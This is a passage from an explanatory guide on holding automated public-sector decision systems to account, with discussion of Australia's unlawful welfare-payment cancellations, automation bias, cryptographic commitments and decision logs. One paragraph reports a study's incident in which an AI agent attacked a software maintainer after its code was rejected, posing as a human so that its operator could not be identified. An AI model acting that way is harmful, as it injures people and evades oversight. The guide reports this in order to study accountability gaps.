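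Courts have much more power, but Daly identifies several limits on what they can do about automated decisions. In *Barre v Canada* (2022), the government used photo comparisons to argue that two refugees were really Kenyans who had entered Canada under other names. The refugees objected that the comparisons probably came from facial recognition software, which is unreliable for Black women. The court overturned the decision to remove their refugee status, mainly because the decision-maker had not given adequate reasons for refusing to look into their objection.

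The refugees in that case had at least suspected that software was involved. A court reviewing an official decision normally considers only the information that the decision-maker had, which may leave out much of what matters about the software. In Canada's system for temporary residence visas, software approves the eligibility of simple applications and leaves harder ones to officers. Daly suggests that officers who see only the harder files may become more suspicious of all of them. A judge reading one applicant's file could not notice this.

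A court may also be unable to offer a useful remedy. Daly argues that students who challenged their 2020 exam grades in England could at best have won a declaration that the grading was unlawful, because a court was very unlikely to order a university to admit them.

A rule may also have no forum to enforce it. Daly wrote in 2023 that Canada's directive on automated decision-making provided no sanctions for departments that failed to comply. The examiner can enter such a directive in the table as a standard, but still has to find a forum that will apply it.

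### When many people contributed

Suppose the supplier trained the model on too few seasonal workers, so their scores are too high. The policy manager then set a low cutoff, and the director left the reviewers too little time to catch the errors. An outsider would struggle to establish what each of them contributed. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways for a forum to deal with it.

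The forum can hold the whole organisation to account. Courts often do this so that they don't need to identify the individuals responsible. This works best for a claimant who wants a refund, but it may have little effect on the managers, especially if taxpayers cover the cost. Alternatively, the forum can hold the person at the top to account for everything and let that person question the staff. Ministers commonly answer to parliament in this way. This gives the forum someone to question, but the forum can end up punishing a leader for something they had little to do with.

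Holding any member of an organisation to account for everything the organisation did is quick but rarely fair. Bovens gives the example of the fraud at Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, where this approach would make a statistician who processed data as accountable as a director who ordered secret accounts. It suits small bodies that decide together, such as a cabinet. Judging each person on their own contribution is much fairer when the forum wants to punish someone, but it requires the most information.

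A forum can use different approaches for different purposes. The regulator could order the benefits office to refund seasonal workers now and spend the next year investigating its managers. If it waited to identify the culprit before ordering refunds, the claimants would wait longer for their money because the office's organisation is complicated.

### When a contract blocks the questions

The table has no row in which the supplier answers to the regulator. This may not matter if the office can get answers from the supplier and pass them on. But suppose the contract treats the training data and test results as trade secrets. When the regulator asks why seasonal workers score so high, the office replies that it does not know, and the supplier replies that it answers only to its customer. The regulator cannot get an explanation from anyone, even though the table looks complete.

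Williams and colleagues list trade secrets among the challenges to accountability. They also cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's observation that software producers tend to deny accountability and leave it to their customers, who are the least able to provide it. The benefits office has no right to inspect the model, so it cannot explain it, though it can be made to refund the money.

The examiner should therefore read the contract as well as the table. The office needs the right to see the test results, to hear about changes to the model before they take effect, and to share what it learns with a regulator or court. If the contract doesn't grant these rights, the regulator needs legal power to question the supplier directly. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues more generally that an organisation must build accountability into the way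 it uses a system before the system acts. If the office first asks for the test results after 2,000 wrong notices, it may have no right to them.

### When a junior reviewer takes the blame

A forum can also hold the wrong person to account. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In an automated system, though, the nearest human operator can take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what happened.

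One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened as intended but jammed open, and water drained away. The control room did not directly display the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

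Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they made the wrong decision partly because they had incorrect information. Other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had known about the blocked pipe for weeks without shutting down the reactor to repair it.

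A reviewer at the benefits office can easily end up in the same position. The reviewer's name is on the decision record, but the names of the people who chose the cutoff and staffing level may not be. If a newspaper reports that an official approved a false debt, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame. The table reduces this risk if the reviewer's row covers only what a reviewer could have done in the time available. Making the reviewer answer for "the accuracy of the notice" would be unfair to someone without the time or power to ensure it.

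### Whether anyone can answer for a learning machine

The procedure so far assumes that someone can always fairly be called to account. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, denies this for machines that learn. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary product, the instructions transfer control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is therefore responsible for the fire, whereas the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

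Matthias argues that when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible for the errors it makes as it learns. Lifts in a tall office building, for example, might adjust to the movement of passengers and one day leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings, and the building's owner did not choose it. These machines learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias also concludes that society is unlikely to give them up, because they are so useful.

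The argument applies less well to the benefits office, whose model stays the same until someone replaces it, so the office can test each version on past records before using it. The argument would apply better if the model adjusted itself every night to the previous day's results.

Even then, the office would have chosen to use a model that it could not fully predict. It cannot know which notices will be wrong, but it may know that about 2,000 will be wrong each year, and it can explain why it accepted that number and how it planned to help the people affected. Matthias rejects statistical knowledge of this kind as a basis for responsibility, because it does not guarantee that the machine will avoid errors. This is a reasonable objection to blaming someone for a particular notice, but the office should still have to explain its decision to send notices at all.

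Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). The public accountability gap is the most relevant to the table. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists" such as Matthias, who think the gap cannot be closed, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope. It also offers an impossibility theorem for groups of humans and AI agents.

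Groups of people can produce a similar gap without any machine. Suppose three officials must decide whether someone owes money, which is true only if the person had undeclared income and received it while on benefits. The first official accepts both points, the second accepts only the undeclared income, and the third only the timing. Each point has a majority, so the panel finds that the person owes the money, although two of its three members believe the opposite. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Braham and van Hees that, for decisions of this general kind, if a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and does not fragment responsibility, one person must be dictating the result.

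A claimant need not solve this puzzle, because the panel, or the office that appointed it, can answer for the finding. The law already treats organisations this way. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* considers the objection that it is enough for the organisation to answer, since nobody expects an autopilot to account for itself. The paper largely agrees, provided the organisation has arranged in advance to be able to answer.

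Kiener argues that AI produces too many responsible people instead of too few. On this view, someone must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener adapts an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver may not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to walk away and say the death had nothing to do with him. The parents can expect him to explain what happened and what care he took.

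The same reasoning applies when several people contribute. In another of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a car's software, which occasionally mistakes a short gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. The car crashes, and it would not have crashed without both the software error and the weaker grip. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because adding another contributor does not excuse the first.

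This conclusion is disputed because many philosophers hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the lorry driver's. Kiener describes the argument as an inference to the best explanation, not a decisive proof. The conclusion also leaves a practical problem, because a claimant with 20 answerable people may get an explanation from each but no refund. The table solves this by naming the party that must answer first.

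In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) defend a newer version of the pessimistic view. They argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible "regardless of effort". They developed 20 diagnostic questions from 15 publications and 27 interviews with AI professionals, each question about one condition that can make accountability impossible. They applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project after the project rejected its code. The agent used a human identity, and nobody could identify the person who operated it.

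That is a failure of accountability, because there was nobody to put in the first column of the table. But Nguyen and colleagues say that accountability is impossible only under the current arrangement. A rule requiring every agent to have a registered operator would change that arrangement. The count of 17 is also hard to interpret, since they did not apply the questions to a system with good accountability for comparison. The questions are more useful for finding missing entries in the table than for proving that nobody could fill them.

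### Answering, causing and deserving blame

Much of this disagreement comes from using "responsible" to mean three different things. A party is answerable if it owes someone an account. It contributed causally if its conduct helped produce the result. It deserves blame if it acted badly, for example carelessly or dishonestly.

Suppose an employer's payroll clerk mistypes a wage, and the benefits office wrongly demands $900 from the worker. The clerk helped cause the error, but the office, not the clerk, owes the worker an explanation of its decision, even if its staff followed a sensible procedure. If a manager had ignored months of warnings about bad payroll data, that manager would deserve more blame than the clerk, who made one slip.

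It can be difficult to measure how much one part of a system contributed to a decision. Li and colleagues studied recommendation software in which nine search routines each select candidate films. The software merges the selections, keeps 200 films and ranks them to produce a list of ten. For one user, *Mary Poppins* ranked 15th and so did not appear. One of the routines had not selected the film, and switching off that routine alone made no difference. Switching off three others still left the film off the list, but then switching off this one as well moved it up to sixth place. The routine had been helping other films take the available places.

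Across 258,809 cases, switching off one component at a time revealed at most 7.45% of the causal contributions that the full method identified. Li and colleagues tested a fairly small system rebuilt for the purpose, and they do not claim that anyone could try every combination in a large commercial one. Still, a supplier's assurance that "we switched off that component and nothing changed" is weak evidence that the component played no part. The researchers link each component to an owner who can be questioned about it, but they do not infer that the owner is to blame or liable.

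If the benefits office had to answer only after such an analysis was complete, the worker could wait years for an explanation of the $900. Treating every request for an explanation as an accusation also gives staff who expect punishment a reason to hide what they know. In Chopra and Singh's example, Bob is accountable to Alice for keeping her data private but shares it to save her life. He still has to explain himself, though he may deserve a reward.

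A penalty also cannot replace an explanation. Chopra and Singh object to theories that treat accountability as a penalty for breaking a rule because, under those theories, someone who had been penalized would have nothing left to explain. A debt collector that pays $300 to everyone who sues over a false demand has compensated those people, but it has not told anyone why it keeps sending the demands.

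## Checking what limits the system and who can stop it

An organisation can explain every bad decision it makes and still keep making them, so an assessor has to check separately what limits the system and who can stop it. The first check is legal authority. If the law does not allow the benefits office to let software send repayment notices, careful review of the notices does not fix that. The assessor then checks what purposes and data the office is allowed to use, what limits are built into the software, how notices are approved before they take effect, and how the office can suspend the system, reverse its decisions and repair the harm.

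A statute, policy or contract can show that a limit has been set, but evidence that the limit works has to come from the running system, for example a payment that the software blocked or a notice that a reviewer cancelled.

### Legal authority to automate the decision

A system can lose its legal authority if its software isn't updated when the law changes. This happened to Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which since 2018 has penalised unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks such as job searches and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, applies the penalties.

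The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how missed tasks can lead to lost payments. Someone who misses a task without a valid reason can get a demerit. After five demerits, and two checks on whether they are capable of the tasks, they enter the "Penalty Zone". The first failure there costs them one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and they must wait four weeks and apply again. Even before any penalty, the usual payment of about A$715 to A$837 a fortnight was below one estimate of the poverty line for a single adult, A$978.

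Until April 2022, the law said that the department's Secretary "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who persistently failed without a reasonable excuse. An officer at Services Australia decided whether the excuse was reasonable. If it was not, the officer recorded the failure, and the computer cancelled the payment automatically.

Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officers now had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. It might not be if, for example, someone missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up later that day. But the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded the failure, and the officers did not consider whether it should be cancelled. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their payments in this way, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful.

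The department's policy team wrongly thought the lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers wrongly thought the policy team understood what the new wording meant. The department said it had made no changes because the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice.

An assessor could easily have missed the problem, because another section of the same law lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own. The law therefore authorised automation in general, but the system left no room for the judgement that this decision now required. Australian courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every such discretion in person, and the ombudsman's guidance is that agencies should get independent legal advice before automating one.

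The assessor should compare the current law with the steps in the software. Wherever the law uses "may", someone should be able to choose not to impose the penalty, and the assessor should ask for real cases in which someone made that choice. The framework could not have produced a case in which an officer rejected the excuse, recorded the failure and kept the payment going. The assessor should also find out whether anyone has checked the software against the law since the law last changed.

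### Permitted purposes and data

The benefits office may have permission to use payroll data to check payments, but not to choose whose home its fraud investigators visit. The data-sharing agreement states this limit. To check whether the office follows it, the assessor can compare the agreement with the data fields that the running model reads, find out who else receives the scores, and ask for an example of a request that the office refused. If the investigators already use the scores, they are using the system for a purpose that nobody approved.

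Removing a forbidden field from the model is not enough, because other fields can substitute for it. Kroll and colleagues note that a tax-audit rule could single out individuals by giving extra weight to a particular postcode, gender and month of birth. Test cases that differ only in gender, like the bank's paired loan applications, show whether the model uses gender directly. They don't detect a postcode used as a substitute for gender, so the assessor should also compare results between groups.

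Limits on a system's purpose matter most when each decision looks reasonable by itself. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city whose software balances costs, environmental targets and performance across all its services. Police patrols gradually move to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra patrols record more incidents there, which brings in more patrols. An official who approved each day's patrols would find no obvious error to correct.

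Santoro proposes limiting in advance what an automated decision system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and when it must pause for review or retraining. The article's example is invented, and it has no data on how well these limits work, but it does identify a harm that case-by-case review is likely to miss.

### Limits enforced in software

An assessor can check the benefits office's promise not to collect money during an objection by filing an objection on a test account, letting the collection date pass and seeing whether the software blocks the collection. The assessor should then try other ways of collecting the money, such as a manual request or a separate program that takes debts out of tax refunds. The assessor should also find out who can switch the block off and whether anyone else would notice.

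Kroll and colleagues explain that examining only a program's inputs and outputs is the least powerful way to test it. Someone who can read the code can aim tests at its weak points. Developers can go further and prove mathematically that a program always has a certain property. But such a proof normally shows only that the program matches its specification. A proof that the cancellation software matched its 2018 specification would not have revealed that the law had changed.

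The software that an inspector tests may also differ from the software that runs. In the United States, many jurisdictions require voting software to be certified before an election. Kroll and colleagues report that officials have often used updated, uncertified versions instead, under pressure to add features or fix bugs.

### Proving that an agency followed its rule

An agency sometimes has good reason to keep its decision rule secret. If a tax authority published the signs of evasion it looks for, tax cheats would avoid them. But when the rule is secret, people have to take the agency's word that it used the same rule for everyone. Kroll and colleagues show how an agency could prove this without publishing the rule. They call the property procedural regularity, which means the agency fixes its rules in advance and applies them consistently.

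The benefits office could do it as follows:

1. Before it sends any notices, the office writes its complete rule as software. It combines the software with a long random number, the opening key, and puts both through a one-way mathematical function. The result is a short string called a cryptographic commitment, which the office publishes in a newspaper or official gazette so that everyone knows its date.
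2. For each person, the office publishes a second commitment to the data it used and a third to the outcome.
3. The office publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the rule in the first commitment, applied to the data in the second, gives the outcome in the third. Anyone can check the proof by computer.
4. If the person appeals, a court can order the office to hand over the rule, the data and the opening keys. The court repeats the calculation. If the results match the published commitments, the office has not altered anything since.

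Nobody can read the rule from a commitment, and the office cannot later find a different rule that matches it. Without the random number, a claimant who knew the rest of the software could guess the cutoff by trying 0.70, then 0.71 and so on until the result matched the published string.

Rules that select people at random need a further safeguard, because the office could repeat the draw until it liked the result. Kroll and colleagues suggest calculating every random choice from one recorded number, the seed. The office should not control the seed alone, so part of it could come from a public draw and part from a number that each applicant writes on the form.

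These steps prove that the office chose its rule before it knew whose cases would come up, that it used the same rule for everyone, and that each outcome follows from the rule. If an employee raised a neighbour's score by hand, the office could not produce a valid proof for that notice.

The method cannot show that the data are true. If an employer mistypes a wage, the office can commit to the wrong figure and still prove that it applied the rule correctly. It also cannot show that the rule is fair, sensible or lawful. Robodebt's income averaging could have passed every step, and so could the Targeted Compliance Framework, which regularly cancelled payments.

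Even so, commitments could have helped expose the framework's error. If the department had published one for its cancellation software, the string would have stayed the same after April 2022, and any outsider could have asked why the program had not changed when the law did.

An agency can also refuse to open a cryptographic commitment, or commit to meaningless data. A court would then know that the agency had misbehaved but not what it was hiding, and might assume the worst. Kroll and colleagues add that the methods can be inefficient for some uses and that designers need to build them in from the start. Many systems will therefore lack them, and an assessor of those systems will have to rely on ordinary records and tests.

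### Approval before a decision takes effect

Human review limits a system only if a decision cannot take effect without it. At the benefits office, the software could hold every notice until one of the five reviewers releases it. The reviewers work a total of 8,000 hours a year, so they can spend an hour on each of the 8,000 notices the office now handles. If notices rose to 80,000 a year, they would have only six minutes for each, and the office would need 50 reviewers to keep spending an hour on each one.

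Suppose a proper check, including a call to the employer, takes 40 minutes. Five reviewers can then check 12,000 notices a year, and the assessor should ask what happens to the other 68,000. If the software holds them until someone checks them, the reviewers' capacity limits the system. If it releases them after 14 days, notices go out unreviewed when the office is busiest.

The reviewer must also decide the right question. In the 964 unlawful Australian cancellations, an officer judged only the person's excuse. The software then decided whether to cancel, which Parliament had wanted someone to consider.

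Reviewers with enough time and the right question may still miss errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are largely unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. The policies then make matters worse by giving faulty software an appearance of legitimacy without correcting its faults.

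Experiments in medicine support the first part of this critique. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%.

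Training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI, into two groups. One group got correct advice from a language model on six cases, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85% for diagnostic accuracy and the second 73%. Both groups got advice, so the study does not show how the doctors would have done without it.

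The best evidence in favour of human review comes from real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software gave each call a risk score. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score misstated the risk, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers did not know about the fault, but they had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them.

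People do not always trust advice from software more than other advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than to follow the same advice from a human expert. This is somewhat reassuring, but a reviewer who trusts an algorithm only as much as a human expert can still be misled by either.

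The call workers' extra information may explain much of the difference between these results. The radiologists had only the image and the suggestion, whereas a benefits reviewer who can telephone the claimant may learn that an employer reported the wrong wage. Some decisions also require facts that no database holds. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promises that before cutting off a payment, human decision-makers will consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness, which software that reads only attendance records cannot take into account.

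Green would require agencies, before they adopt a system, to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works and to open that evidence to public review. The benefits office could run a trial in which an independent team fully investigates 400 notices that the reviewers have already dealt with. The team might find that 100 of the notices were wrong, and that the reviewers had cancelled 30 of these along with 15 of the 300 correct ones.

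They therefore caught 30% of the errors and wrongly cancelled 5% of the valid notices. If 2,000 of the year's 8,000 notices are wrong, reviewers like these would stop 600 of them and let 1,400 through, while cancelling about 300 valid notices. This is better than no review, but the office could not honestly call it a safeguard against wrong notices. It would probably do more good by correcting the model or raising the cutoff.

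### Suspension

The organisation that runs a system, an outside authority or both may have the power to suspend it. The department's own Secretary paused cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework on 4 July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found a significant delay between the discovery of the error and the pause, and the department did not tell the Ombudsman about the problem until late November 2024. *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, a report by InnovationAus, quotes the finding that the department appeared to have passed the risk from cancellation decisions to job seekers.

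The pause also missed some cancellations. It covered only the section of the law on persistent failures. The system could also cancel payments under the reconnection requirement, a section on people who do not get back in touch with their employment service. Another 45 people wrongly lost their payments this way before the Secretary paused those cancellations too, on 24 September 2024. An assessor should list every way a system can produce the same harm and check that an order to stop covers all of them.

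The gap between the two pauses was almost 12 weeks. At the benefits office, a delay that long would send out about 1,850 more notices, of which some 460 could be wrong. The assessor can measure the likely delay with a drill, in which a manager orders a stop and someone times how long it takes for the last notice to go out. Notices already at the printer or in the post count as well.

Stopping a system can also do harm. People keep their money when the office stops sending repayment notices, but if it switched off the software that approves new claims, applicants would have nothing to live on, so the office would need staff or a simpler program ready to approve claims instead.

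An outside authority needs its own means of stopping the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that cancellations for persistent failure not resume until the Secretary was satisfied that they would be lawful. The recommendation was not binding, and it left the judgement to the Secretary. A court could declare a cancellation unlawful, and Parliament could repeal the penalties. The assessor should find out which of these bodies could act before the next batch of decisions, and whether any has done so.

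### Reversal and repair

Reversing a decision may not repair its effects. Restarting someone's payments does not return the weeks of income they missed or undo an eviction. The assessor should therefore check how many people got their money back, how much they received and how long they waited.

An appeal can be too slow to protect someone who depends on the payment in dispute. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man who claimed unemployment benefit in June 2025. Services Australia granted the claim on 21 July and cancelled it two days later because he had not entered into a job plan in time. The tribunal gave its decision on 16 July 2026, almost a year after the cancellation. An appeal limits harm much better if the penalty does not take effect until the appeal is over.

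Repair also depends on who has to start the process. In December 2025, the government announced compensation money for people who had suffered from unlawful cancellations. DEWR said it would consider whether each person had found a job, earned too much to qualify or received another government payment at the time. It used its own data to find the people most likely to be eligible and began inviting them to claim in October 2026, more than two years after the first pause. Anyone else can apply without an invitation. Shepparton News reports that many people had to make great efforts to recover money, including producing detailed historical documents.

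The department already knows whose payments it cancelled, so it could do more of this work itself. As well as case-by-case remedies, the Commonwealth Ombudsman suggested large-scale ones because they would be simpler and quicker for everyone. At the benefits office, if a quarter of the 2,000 people with wrong notices applied for refunds, 1,500 would get nothing. Automatic refunds would reach nearly all of them, but would also pay some people who had lost little.

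### The return of penalties in October 2026

The pause did not stop every penalty. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) said in August 2025 that the system was still suspending the payments of hundreds of thousands of people each quarter. A suspension temporarily stops a person's income and can end when the person gets back in touch.

The consulting firm Deloitte, which reviewed the whole computer system for the department, found in June 2025 that it had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the law. Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

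In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Simon Duggan (2026), the department's Secretary, planned to resume penalties in stages, starting with two kinds if testing succeeded. On 26 October 2026 the department resumed cancelling payments to people who do not meet a reconnection requirement within four weeks, and suspending payments to people who refuse suitable work. The penalty behind the 964 unlawful cancellations stayed on hold until the department could put human decision-makers in place, which it expected to do in early 2027.

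The first penalties to return therefore included cancellations under the section that had affected 45 people after the original pause. *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026) is a joint objection from five organisations in the department's advisory group for the framework. They said that more than 80,000 payments had been cancelled under these rules in a single year before the pause, and that the department had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decision-making. They also reported waits of more than three hours on the phone line people use to contest penalties.

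In a second statement, *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, the Antipoverty Centre said the restored rules allow cancellation without human oversight. It also reported that the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, had called the system's legality "a matter for the secretary".

*'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department based its case on the changes it had made, citing "necessary IT changes" and better guidance and training. The five organisations that criticised it oppose all compulsory activities for people on benefits, so they would not accept any version of the penalties. But their complaint about missing evidence does not depend on that view. A supporter of the penalties could also want to see the test results and know how many of the first cancellations an independent reviewer would overturn.

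The two sides also disagree about the size of the original problem. Economic Justice Australia, one of the five, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. The ombudsman's figure of 964 covers only one section of the law, so much of the gap depends on whether cancellations under other sections were lawful.

One promised limit was also missing. The 2022 law that introduced the word "may" required the Secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework, with rules on fairness, bias, privacy and human rights in online employment services, but set no deadline. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses when the penalties resumed.

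In December 2025, DEWR promised to keep reductions and cancellations on hold until it could "clearly" demonstrate that the process complied with the law. It did not say who would decide whether it had done so. Duggan later answered this by saying penalties would resume "once I am satisfied".

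## Deciding what to record and who can read it

Outsiders can check an agency's claim that it has fixed its software only if the agency has kept suitable records and gives them access. The records should let someone trace a single decision, the version of the system that made it, and the human choices behind the system's purpose and design. An authority with less complete records can sometimes halt a system and order refunds, but it will struggle to find the error in one person's case.

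*Outlining Traceability* arrived at similar requirements by comparing AI principles and policy documents from around the world. It then matched the requirements with the tools developers already have and found gaps.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which Kroll describes, shows why a log of what the software did is not enough. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, the software crashed when it tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. The backup copy was running the same calculation, so it failed too. The guidance software then received bad data and steered the rocket so far off course that it destroyed itself, a direct loss of about $370 million.

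A log could establish that sequence, but not why the calculation was running. The calculation kept the rocket balanced on the ground and had no use after lift-off. The developers had left it running in case of a brief delay to the launch, and the inquiry found that nobody had fully analysed or understood that choice. At the benefits office, a memo or meeting minutes could record why the policy manager chose 0.75.

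### What to keep from each stage

English courts have long reviewed how officials make decisions rather than whether the results are right. They ask whether the official considered the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones, avoided bias and did not hand the decision to someone else. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies this approach to software. A court can examine which factors the designers selected, what data they trained the model on and what an officer did with the output, without understanding the model's calculations.

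Cobbe and colleagues call a system reviewable if its operators keep the records that such an examination needs. They divide the process into four stages and twelve steps. For the benefits office, the records might be as follows:

| Stage | Steps | Records the office might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why the director wanted the system, what harm to claimants the office expected, the contract with the supplier |
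| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Where the past cases came from, how the supplier filled in missing wages, which models it rejected, error rates for seasonal workers |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff instructions, a record of each notice, what happened to the people who received one |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the system, what they found, what the office changed, who obtained which records |

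Some of these choices cannot be inferred from the results. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of an American model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the model rated black defendants as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white defendants. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. The two sides were describing different kinds of fairness, and in practice no model could have satisfied both. An office in this position should record which kind it chose and why.

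The records must also describe what staff actually do. The benefits office's manual may require reviewers to call the employer before they release a notice, but only a call log can show whether they did.

Organisations should select what they record rather than keep everything. Cobbe and colleagues want information that is relevant to the person who will judge it, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. A regulator may learn less from ten million lines of log files than from ten well-chosen pages, and an organisation with something to hide can send the log files deliberately to obscure it. More often, records are inadequate because people don't expect anyone to ask why they dropped a variable or rejected a supplier, so they leave the reason out.

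### Data that crosses organisations

Even excellent records at the benefits office may start too late to show where a wage figure came from. The figure passes from an employer's payroll clerk to the tax agency, then to the benefits office, and perhaps on to a debt collector. Each organisation logs its own part under its own reference number, so nobody can trace the figure all the way through.

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, propose recording the inputs to a decision, the decision itself and the effects that follow from it. They observe that people usually lose sight of data once it crosses a boundary between organisations or pieces of software. For each transfer, the parties should therefore record when it happened, who sent the data to whom and on what basis, and any conditions on the data's use. A shared reference number would let an investigator link these records.

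The office can follow the chain back to find out that the employer sent a wrong wage, and forward to find everyone who relied on it. If the office cancels a debt but does not tell the collector, the person may go on receiving demands.

This kind of tracing often requires no knowledge of how a model works. Singh and colleagues point out that legal questions are usually about which organisations took part, what they did with the data and what the risks were. It is harder to get separate organisations to keep compatible records. The 2018 paper sets out a concept and a research programme but does not test whether organisations would do so.

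### One complete decision record

Suppose a claimant correctly reports earning $1,200 in February. The employer's payroll clerk swaps two digits and reports $2,100. Under the office's rules, benefits fall by one dollar for every dollar earned, so the software calculates an overpayment of $900. The model scores the case at 0.78, above the cutoff of 0.75, and the office sends a repayment notice.

European law requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically but does not specify a format. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, found more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions. None covered the model, the written rules, the links to other systems and the human oversight together. Solozobov's alternative, the Decision Event Schema, puts them all into one record with six groups of properties. A full record of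 this case might contain:

| Property group | What it covers | Entry for this case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | What the system knew | Monthly payroll check; claimant reported $1,200; payroll file of 4 March shows $2,100; fingerprint of the software settings in use |
| Decision logic | How it reached the result | Model version 4.2 gave 0.78; rule version 7 sends a notice at 0.75 or above; result: notice for $900 |
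| Decision boundary | Which other systems took part | Wage came from the tax agency; result went to the letter and collection software; if the payroll file is late, the check waits |
| Decision quality indicators | How far to trust the result | 11 of 12 expected items present; payslip missing; model last checked against real outcomes 14 months earlier; high-risk decision |
| Human override record | Whether a person changed the result | No override; reviewer R3 had the case open for four minutes |
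| Temporal metadata | When it happened, and protection against changes | 5 March, 10:42:07; record number 1,412; hash of record 1,411; hash of this record; full detail; keep for six years |

Only ten fields are compulsory at every level of detail, including the time, the record number, the type of decision, the result and whether a person overrode it. From a record with just these fields, the claimant would learn that a notice went out at 10:42 and that nobody stopped it. The score, the cutoff and both wages would be missing, so the office should keep a full record of every notice.

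The schema requires a record of who overrode the software and why, but it doesn't require the reviewer's identity or reasons when a reviewer looks at an automated result and lets it stand. This gap matters at the benefits office because most of the harm there comes from wrong notices that reviewers let through, so the office has added the reviewer's code and the four minutes to its record.

With a trained model, even a full record contains the score of 0.78 but not the reasoning behind it. Solozobov acknowledges this limit, and the schema suits written rules much better than it suits AI agents.

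### Which version made the decision

Recording a model's fingerprint is safer than recording a label such as "Model version 4.2", because a supplier could change the model without changing the label. A fingerprint is a short string that a computer calculates from the model's files and settings, so any change to them produces a different string.

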